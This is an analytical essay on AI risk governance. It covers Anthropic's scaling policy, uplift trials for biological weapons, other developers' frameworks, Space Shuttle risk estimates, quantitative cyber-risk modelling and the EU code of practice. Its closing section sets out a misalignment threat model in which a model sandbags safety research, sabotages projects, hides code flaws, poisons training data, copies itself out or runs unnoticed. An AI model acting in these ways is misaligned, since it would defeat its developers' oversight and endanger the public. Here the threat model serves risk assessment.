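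Setting such a buffer requires knowing what a model would score on a test long before it became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish" the buffer. According to the company's running record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), existing techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this added little risk while models' abilities were improving smoothly.

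The review also found that one round of tests finished three days late, a minor lapse. More seriously, some tests omitted basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. These omissions can make a model look less capable than it is, which uses up some of the buffer without anyone noticing.

Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, because outsiders could not easily have discovered the problem. But its remedy was to drop the sixfold figure and ask staff for informal forecasts instead. The new version of the policy also allowed six months between tests and stopped specifying tests in advance. Staff now had to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests may miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. This is true, but a company that chooses its tests after building the model can more easily influence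 the result.

The revised rules partly made up for this by also putting the burden of proof on Anthropic. The relevant threshold in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold, Anthropic had to treat the model as having passed it.

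### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with level 3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called this the policy's first real test. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards, but could not rule out that it did. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, came out at the same time with level 2 safeguards.

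The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's performance. Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison because it is the easiest alternative for a would-be attacker to use. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

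*Claude 4*, a technical summary of the model's documentation, reports that people without Claude scored an average of 25% and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had set the level of concern at 2.8 times and judged the result close enough to call for caution.

The trial was too small to distinguish the measured uplift of 2.5 from the threshold of 2.8. Each average had a margin of ±13 percentage points, so the uplift could have been as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score with Claude would have given an uplift of 2.9, above the threshold.

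A ratio is also an awkward measure for scores that cannot exceed 100%. If people with only the internet had averaged 40%, even perfect plans from the Claude group would have given an uplift of only 2.5 times, so no model could have reached the threshold.

Other evidence was mixed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that expert testers saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process. But Opus 4 made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers, and on some automated biology tasks it was no better than its predecessor. The decision therefore depended on the burden of proof, and a developer who required proof of danger could have released Opus 4 under level 2.

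### The costs of acting and waiting

Acting had large but tolerable drawbacks. Anthropic expected level 3 security to occupy 5–10% of its employees, and the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists. Waiting for better evidence could have meant holding back a finished product or releasing it with weaker safeguards. The best trial of mid-2025 models did not produce results until nine months later.

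Suppose the safeguards cost $200 million a year, and a catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage. They are then worth their cost if they reduce its annual probability by more than one in 1,000. Nobody could have shown in May 2025 whether they did. But Anthropic could relax the safeguards later if they proved unnecessary, whereas it could not recall a stolen model. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the decision as "precautionary and provisional", which fits this reasoning.

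Preparation made the decision much easier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the safeguards when its latest model did not yet need them, because it expected a later one might. Like the Thames planners, Anthropic allowed for lead time. The episode is therefore only weak evidence of what the company would have done if the safeguards had not been ready and the policy had required a pause.

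On the day of the release, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The policy's history gives this charge some support. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define level 4, and the tests for it, before training a level 3 model. It dropped this promise in March 2025. By then it had described the next weapons threshold, for help to state weapons programmes, but not the safeguards that would go with it.

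Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard eight days before the release. The standard no longer had to prevent theft of the model by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that run it. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft by one of its few employees with such access. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic should expect suspicion for loosening a rule just before first applying it.

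OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as having "High" biological capability under its scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, and applied the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. That month the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trials by OpenAI or five other developers, so OpenAI probably had less direct evidence about novices than Anthropic did. The two decisions show that a rule based on "cannot rule out" can work at more than one developer, but not that either model was dangerous.

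### A trial in a real laboratory

A written plan is not enough to make a weapon, because laboratory work also takes manual skills that people struggle to learn from text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested those skills directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models, which included Claude Opus 4, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that block dangerous requests.

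The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI models cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

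The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both rates and wrongly expecting a large difference. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

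AI showed some signs of helping with smaller steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low success rates had weakened the main one, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would.

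The models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice the errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### What the null result leaves open

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It should lower estimates of how dangerous Opus 4 was, and it makes it somewhat more likely, but does not establish, that the level 3 safeguards were unnecessary for that model.

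Anthropic's rule required safeguards unless the company could rule out significant help, and the trial could not rule it out either. The upper limit of both its intervals, 2.62, is not comparable with Anthropic's 2.8, because Anthropic's figure was a ratio of scores on a written plan, while Hong and colleagues compared the proportions of people who completed practical tasks. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A model could help with planning and purchasing without making anyone better at growing cells.

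Real attackers might also differ from the participants, who had four hours of training in using AI and could work on the tasks only during the sessions. A determined group could take years and share the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

When Anthropic made the decision in May 2025, it had one small trial, with a result close to the company's limit, and the laboratory trial had not begun. Even a precise null result later would not have shown that the decision was wrong at the time.

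The trial provides even less information about newer models. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, describes another uplift trial on planning. Participants made an average of 6.6 critical errors when using Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 4.3 when using the later Claude Mythos Preview. Average scores ranged from 27% without AI to 68% with a version of Mythos Preview that could carry out tasks by itself. The drop in critical errors is worrying because such errors were one reason to doubt that Opus 4 could help an attacker much. But this trial was also done on paper, and Hong and colleagues' main lesson is that performance on paper can overstate what novices achieve in the laboratory. Only another laboratory trial with current models could settle the matter, and developers would probably release newer models before the results were available.

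### Version 3 separates plans from recommendations

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding its thresholds hard to apply. In February, it wrote of a threshold for automating AI research that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Anthropic stopped listing the controls that future models would require at each safety level. In version 3, each threshold has two separate entries, one for what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and one for what it thinks every developer should do. For biological and chemical weapons, they are roughly as follows:

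| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known kinds of weapon | Maintain or improve the level 3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help for better-resourced teams to make new kinds of weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and suggest to governments how to detect and respond to the threat | A similar argument that holds even against well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |

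Anthropic attributes the split to a collective action problem. The total danger depends on every developer, so if one company pauses while less careful rivals continue, those rivals determine how fast the technology advances, and the world may be less safe. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard if other developers do not.

In the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. Both promises apply only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological weapons threshold would not trigger either. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause in other cases, but it has not committed to doing so.

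### From significant help to replacing a specialist

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of weapon. Under the February version, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new version, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier. This means a well-funded team that included people with recent doctorates could use the model to get all the way from design to deployment without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

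Anthropic made the threshold harder to cross in two respects. If a team already has such a specialist and a model cuts the team's work from three years to one, that would count as significant help under the February wording, but the model might not cross the new threshold because it has not replaced the specialist. A model that could replace the specialist at most stages, but not all, would not cross it either.

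In other respects, the new version lowered the threshold or made it less likely to shift as models improve. The February threshold concerned damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19. The new version also suggests comparing a team using the model with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. With this fixed baseline, a model cannot seem harmless merely because the previous year's models were almost as dangerous.

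Anthropic said it changed the wording to track the threat more closely. "Significantly help" was vague. Even a good summary of the scientific literature helps an expert team, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether the help was significant. The new wording identifies what the model must replace, but whether a model meets it is hard to test. An experiment would have to compare teams using the model with teams led by people from a very small group, on a task that nobody can safely carry out in full. Assessors will have to infer the answer from tests of separate steps, which brings back much of the subjective judgement.

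### Whether Anthropic weakened its commitments

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, gives the most balanced account of version 3. They at first disliked the new version, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, which they think makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. Williams and Freund expect much less reaction if Anthropic publishes an assessment that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway.

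Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view for several reasons. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing Risk Reports and a list of safety goals. The old commitment was also weaker than many people believed, because an escape clause let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Finally, a company has a strong incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so forces it to pause or build very expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about such constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep.

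The point about incentives is the strongest argument for the change. Assessors steered their rating of the Nimrod's fire hazard towards "tolerable" under much weaker pressure than the prospect of halting a company's main business. But the change also makes a finding of danger matter much less, because the 2023 rule required action in response, whereas version 3 often requires only a published explanation. Anthropic could instead have kept the required action and had someone outside the company judge the danger.

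Every developer can make the argument about rivals, which weakens it. If five companies each continue because the other four would, none of them pauses, even if all five would prefer to. Anthropic made conditional promises to try to avoid this outcome, but it concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective, it should push harder for regulation.

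Version 3 therefore weakened Anthropic's commitments about future models but kept its protections for existing ones. The company said so openly and explained why, which makes the change easier to judge.

### How other developers' policies compare

For SaferAI, a research organisation, Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the scaling policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In the versions they read, Anthropic was not the only company that left itself leeway.

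Under OpenAI's policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders decide and may accept the remaining risk, but a committee of the board can reverse their decision. Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, made its policy less specific between versions 2 and 3. It replaced a description of the dangerous knowledge it was looking for, about biological and other weapons, with the phrase "uplift in reference scenarios". It also began to let a comparison with competitors' models count in favour of releasing its own, an excuse that Anthropic had tried to exclude in 2023.

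Stelling and colleagues scored each policy on 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of 12 companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
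| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The bottom row shows that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could close many of the gaps with methods already in use. Governance has the most room for improvement, because companies could adopt the risk committees and internal auditors that banks use. The low best-practice score for analysing risks suggests that nobody has a good method yet.

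Two of the low scores concern the central problems of deep uncertainty. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk not already on their lists, and the other three scored 10% or less. No company reached 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept.

The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company can score well by promising things it does not do, or badly by keeping good practices private. A clearly stated threshold also earns marks even if it is far too high. SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy, and G42 came third with 24%. The benchmark came from earlier work by one of the raters. Stelling and colleagues published the reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can at least check them.

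Ratings of the same company can differ widely. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and another project, AI Lab Watch, gave it 5%, though both gave Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they marked only the written policies, where Meta was more explicit about how harm could occur, while other raters also count safety research and published test results. A regulator who wanted to use such ratings would first have to decide whether to reward companies' promises or their conduct.

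## Expert probability estimates for Space Shuttle losses and AI-assisted cyberattacks

Most thresholds in AI developers' scaling policies are based on what a model can do, not how much harm to expect from it. Some researchers want developers to estimate the harm itself, asking experts for probabilities where there are no records. They think a rough number is more useful than a category such as "high" or "critical". NASA's Space Shuttle programme provides a test of this view because NASA sorted dangerous parts into categories, while its engineers and managers also gave numerical estimates. The record of 135 flights showed which estimates were more accurate.

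### A list that ranked parts only by severity

NASA and its contractors asked how each part of the Shuttle could fail and what the worst effect would be. They rated a part Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the Shuttle or kill the crew, and Criticality 1R if that could happen only after a backup had failed too. Criticality 2 meant loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 covered everything else. The most serious parts went on a critical items list. NASA's design rules called for backups, so a Criticality 1 part could fly only under a waiver, which required engineers to explain in writing why the risk was acceptable.

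The list was like a risk matrix without the likelihood axis. Hundreds of parts shared the top category, and a manager who could afford to redesign ten of them could not tell from the list which ten were most likely to fail. In *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), a committee of the US National Research Council advised NASA to start estimating probabilities.

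One part on the list was a joint in the solid-fuel boosters, where two rubber O-rings were meant to keep hot gas from escaping. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident traced the joint's history in a 1986 report. NASA moved the joint from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1 in December 1982 because the second ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. It approved a waiver in March 1983. In the summer of 1985, after finding worse damage to the seals, managers imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for every flight that followed. On 28 January 1986, gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right booster. The Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

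Like the Nimrod's assessors, NASA had recorded the hazard that caused the disaster, and it had rated the severity correctly. But a severity category gives managers little reason to stop a particular launch when it covers hundreds of parts and they routinely waive it.

NASA had once tried to estimate risk numerically. Bell and Esch (1989), in *The Space Shuttle: A Case of Subjective Engineering*, report that early in the Apollo programme, General Electric put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5%. NASA's administrator feared that publishing such figures would do irreparable harm, and the agency stopped estimating risk this way. Apollo's later success suggests that the figure was far too pessimistic, so his distrust had some basis, but NASA also lost a way to compare dangers.

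### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the Shuttle and its crew. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he reported answers ranging from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates mostly from working engineers and the lowest from managers. NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and ended the programme in 2011.

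| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.00135 | About one in a million |

Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about 1 in 68. At 95% confidence, the average risk could have been from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. That range excludes the managers' figure but is too wide to establish the engineers'.

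The two figures also came from different kinds of reasoning. A safety officer told Feynman that about 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the risk slightly below 1 in 100. NASA's officials replied that a vehicle carrying people had to be far more reliable than that. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that its reliability was close to perfect or that it ought to be.

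However, engineers disagreed among themselves, and working closely with the hardware did not guarantee a realistic estimate. For the main engines, Feynman reported failure probability estimates of 1 in 300 from engineers at a NASA centre and 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer.

Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle's flight record could not have settled the argument. It had flown 24 times without a loss, which had a 79% chance of happening if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 and an almost 100% chance if it was 1 in 100,000. People could check the estimates only after a disaster, because one loss in 25 flights was nearly 800 times more likely at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 than at 1 in 100,000.

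In 2011 NASA's analysts estimated that the risk of losing the shuttle had been about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, according to NPR's *Early Space Shuttle Flights Riskier Than Estimated* (2011). On those figures, the chance of completing 24 flights safely was 7%, and the engineers had underestimated the early risk about tenfold. By the end of the programme, after many repairs and redesigns, NASA estimated the risk at about 1 in 90.

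The retrospective figures do not prove that the early flights were so dangerous. They imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights. There was one, but if the figures were correct, one or none would still happen about a quarter of the time. The analysts also knew about faults that the accidents had revealed. Their work shows how much a risk estimate can change once people know what to include in it.

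### Whether a number would have stopped the launch

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later told the commission that he could not quantify his concern and could say only that such cold was "away from goodness" in the data. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. In this case, asking for a number put Boisjoly at a disadvantage.

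An overall figure of 1 in 100 would probably not have changed the decision, since it applied equally to the flights NASA had already accepted. The managers needed to know how much more dangerous it was to launch that morning than to wait for warmer weather.

Before the Challenger launch, there was enough data for a rough answer on whether cold made O-ring damage more likely. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) examined the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. Heat had damaged O-rings in the joints between booster segments on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage only about one time in 250. The discussion before the launch had concentrated on flights with damage, which hid the pattern by leaving out the undamaged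 flights, most of which had been warm.

Dalal and colleagues estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F (−1°C), compared with about 2% at 60°F (16°C). The 13% figure is an extrapolation, because no earlier flight had launched below 53°F, and Dalal and colleagues already knew to study temperature. But a manager given both estimates would have had to explain why the launch could not wait. Managers under schedule pressure might still have disputed the extrapolation and launched.

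Better risk estimates did not prevent the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia. In 1990 the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that about 15% of the Shuttle's heat-shield tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure. They identified insulation falling from the fuel tank as one source of damage. In 2003 a piece of that insulation broke a panel on the front edge of Columbia's wing, and hot gas entered during re-entry. The panel was part of the heat shield but not one of the tiles they had ranked, though their study had drawn attention to this kind of accident.

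### Six steps from an AI benchmark to dollars

SaferAI, which rated developers' scaling policies, has proposed a method for quantifying risks from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack. The most detailed example in the second paper concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

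The first step is to choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. In one such scenario, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees by exploiting flaws in websites and other internet-connected systems. They steal each company's data and lock its files.

The second step breaks the attack into stages, such as getting in, gaining administrator privileges and copying data out. The attack succeeds only if every stage does. The model's other inputs are the number of groups, the number of attacks each makes in a year and the damage from a successful attack.

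Third, the researchers estimate the harm without AI. They start with about 700 criminal affiliates and narrow them down by size, target and technique to about 10 groups, each attempting 200 attacks a year. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives an attack a 6.4% chance of succeeding overall. A successful attack does about $0.8 million of damage, mostly in recovery costs. The annual total is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

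The fourth step is to choose evidence about AI. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. The benchmark is sometimes a poor match for the activity being assessed. For example, they linked ransom negotiations to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, which has little to do with persuading a company to pay.

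Estimating a system's ability from its benchmark score also takes judgement. The best system the researchers knew of had found five of BountyBench's flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The researchers treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and none of the harder ones, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding the 15th would exceed 113.

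Fifth, experts estimate how an AI with a given ability would change each number in the model. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss their reasons and revise their answers. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who took part worked only on the ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, they also asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts.

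In the last step, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every part of the model from that expert's ranges and calculates the annual harm. Repeating this 100,000 times produces a distribution. With the simulated experts, the results for ransomware were:

| AI available to attackers | Most likely annual harm | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI of late 2025, as measured by the benchmarks | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |
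| AI that can do every benchmark task | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $103 million figure is barely above the $102 million without AI, but the two are not comparable. The $102 million is a product of single best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a distribution with a long upper tail. A lognormal curve with the same 5th and 95th percentiles, for example, has an average of about $450 million. The model's average harm did rise with AI, but someone who quoted only the most likely values would conclude that AI had made almost no difference.

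The range matters more than either figure because its upper end is about 200 times its lower end, even though ransomware is a common crime with years of records. The nine human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### How accurate such estimates are

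An expert is well calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. SaferAI's figures haven't been tested this way because nobody has measured the losses that AI caused in each scenario. The researchers instead tested the experts' consistency, which doesn't show whether their estimates are correct. They compared the width of each human expert's ranges with the distance of the expert's best guess from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the others and some hardly did.

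In a different check, described in the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can spot a bad estimate in a familiar field, but the check involved only one person and does not show how large an error must be for a reviewer to notice it.

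The simulated experts were less reliable. They sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could do harder tasks, although the instructions said it could do all the easier ones too. In two of the nine scenarios, total harm fell when attackers gained access to late-2025 AI. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the narrower ranges of their estimates. SaferAI's formula adds the two extremes to four times the most likely value and divides by six. If an expert estimates that there are at least 1, most likely 10 and at most 40 attackers, the average is 13.5. If the expert keeps the best guess at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10, which lowers the expected harm by about a quarter even if the expert doesn't believe that AI deters anyone.

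Results from other fields are a reason for caution about expert estimates. Organisers can test experts on questions whose answers the organisers know, and give more weight to those who do well. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 studies that did this and found that most individual experts were poorly calibrated, while combinations weighted by performance did better. SaferAI gave its experts some calibration practice but weighted them equally.

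The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a closer comparison because it tested predictions about AI. Biologists and forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. They also expected AI to provide a large benefit. The trial did not find one, but it was too small to rule one out.

### What numbers reveal and leave out

The best argument for numerical estimates is that they let people see where they disagree. Suppose two experts both say that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware. When asked for figures, one expects twice as many attackers, while the other expects the same number of attackers to succeed twice as often. They predict the same total harm, but the second expert has more reason to spend money on better company defences. SaferAI's readers can also challenge a specific assumption, such as the share of criminal groups that attack small firms. NASA's managers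 gave no comparable derivation for their estimate of 1 in 100,000, so it was little more informative than calling the Shuttle "safe".

Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing changes, the modelers know to review it. This check is less useful when the estimate's range is 200-fold, because almost any result will fit. AI models and criminals' methods also change at the same time, so it is hard to tell what caused a rise or fall in losses.

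The most serious objection is that a calculation covers only the risks that people put into it. Suppose there are two known, independent ways into a network, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. If there is also an unknown third way, independent of the others, with a 20% chance, the true figure is 61%. Engineers sometimes add a term for such omissions, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. Nobody knows what the term should be, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the list is complete.

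Failures may also not be independent. Two O-rings that each fail once in 1,000 flights would fail together once in a million flights if the failures were unrelated, but cold weather stiffened both rings at once. A shared error could likewise affect every AI estimate. If testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, the estimates based on those tests will be too low. SaferAI's figures also leave out the effects of better defences and of safeguards on the AI, and this omission would make the figures too high.

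The method works worst for harms that have never happened. If amateurs do not currently attack uranium-processing plants, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so someone would have to invent the number of future attackers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, defends relying on experts in such cases because American nuclear regulators do so. That is a fair precedent for the procedure, but an engineer estimating how a valve might fail knows the plant's design, and nobody has a comparable design for loss of control of an AI system. Breaking an unfamiliar disaster into detailed steps may also make it seem more likely, as it did for the experts in Tetlock's experiments.

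These objections apply more to some uses of a probability estimate than to others. A comparison of two options can be useful even when both totals are wrong, provided that the errors affect both in much the same way. The estimate for a launch at 31°F against one at 60°F was such a comparison. A claim that the total risk is below some limit is much harder to support, because one pathway missing from the estimate can make it false.

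### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The act's rules on these models took effect in August 2025, with the European Commission due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

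Companies that sign the chapter agree to model how each of these harms could happen and to estimate its probability and severity. Under the code, they may give these estimates as a probability distribution, a score or a risk matrix, and may use words such as "unlikely" and "high" instead of numbers. They can therefore meet the requirement with either SaferAI's method or a grid like the one in the UK's National Risk Register.

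Companies must also state in advance how much risk they will accept. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies compare their estimates with risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what models can do. They may release a model only if every large-scale risk is acceptable. Each company chooses its own acceptable level, but setting it beforehand makes it harder to relax the standard just before a launch, as NASA did with its waivers.

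The code leaves the content of the tiers to developers too. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows what a company might write. It includes at least one tier beyond the abilities of the company's current models and an estimate of when a model might reach it. One tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can solve, half the time, problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. This threshold is clear enough to test, but it does not specify how much damage society should expect from such a model.

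Other industries limit the harm itself. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar system for AI. Developers would estimate the risk, independent experts would check the work, and regulators would compare the result with a limit set in advance. They would combine this with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, as the nuclear industry does, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet give such guarantees for current AI models.

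Regulators would need much narrower estimates to enforce a numerical limit. A limit of $500 million a year for the ransomware scenario, for example, would fall inside SaferAI's range both for the AI of late 2025 and for an AI that could do every benchmark task. A developer could use the most likely value to argue that both AIs meet the limit, while a regulator who used the 95th percentile would reject both.

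## Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports and METR's reviews of them

The EU code lets developers describe risks in words instead of numbers. Anthropic does this in its Risk Reports, the public assessments that version 3 of its scaling policy requires. It published the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. Both use terms such as "low" and "very low" to rate the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models after allowing for safeguards. METR has reviewed parts of both reports, and Anthropic has corrected one rating after finding a gap in its safeguards, so outsiders can see how well some of the arguments behind these ratings held up.

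### Eight pathways to catastrophe

The August report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026. The two most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly better overall. The report's most formal argument concerns misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's threat model, an organisation gives a model powerful access to its systems. The model then uses that access, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's work or decisions in ways that make serious harm more likely later.

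Anthropic lists eight pathways, which fall into four pairs:

| Target | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Putting too little effort into it across the board; sabotaging particular projects |
| Future AI models | Hiding flaws in code that would help them misbehave; corrupting their training data |
| Human control | Copying itself to outside computers; running unnoticed inside Anthropic |
| Other organisations | Undermining research at other AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments |

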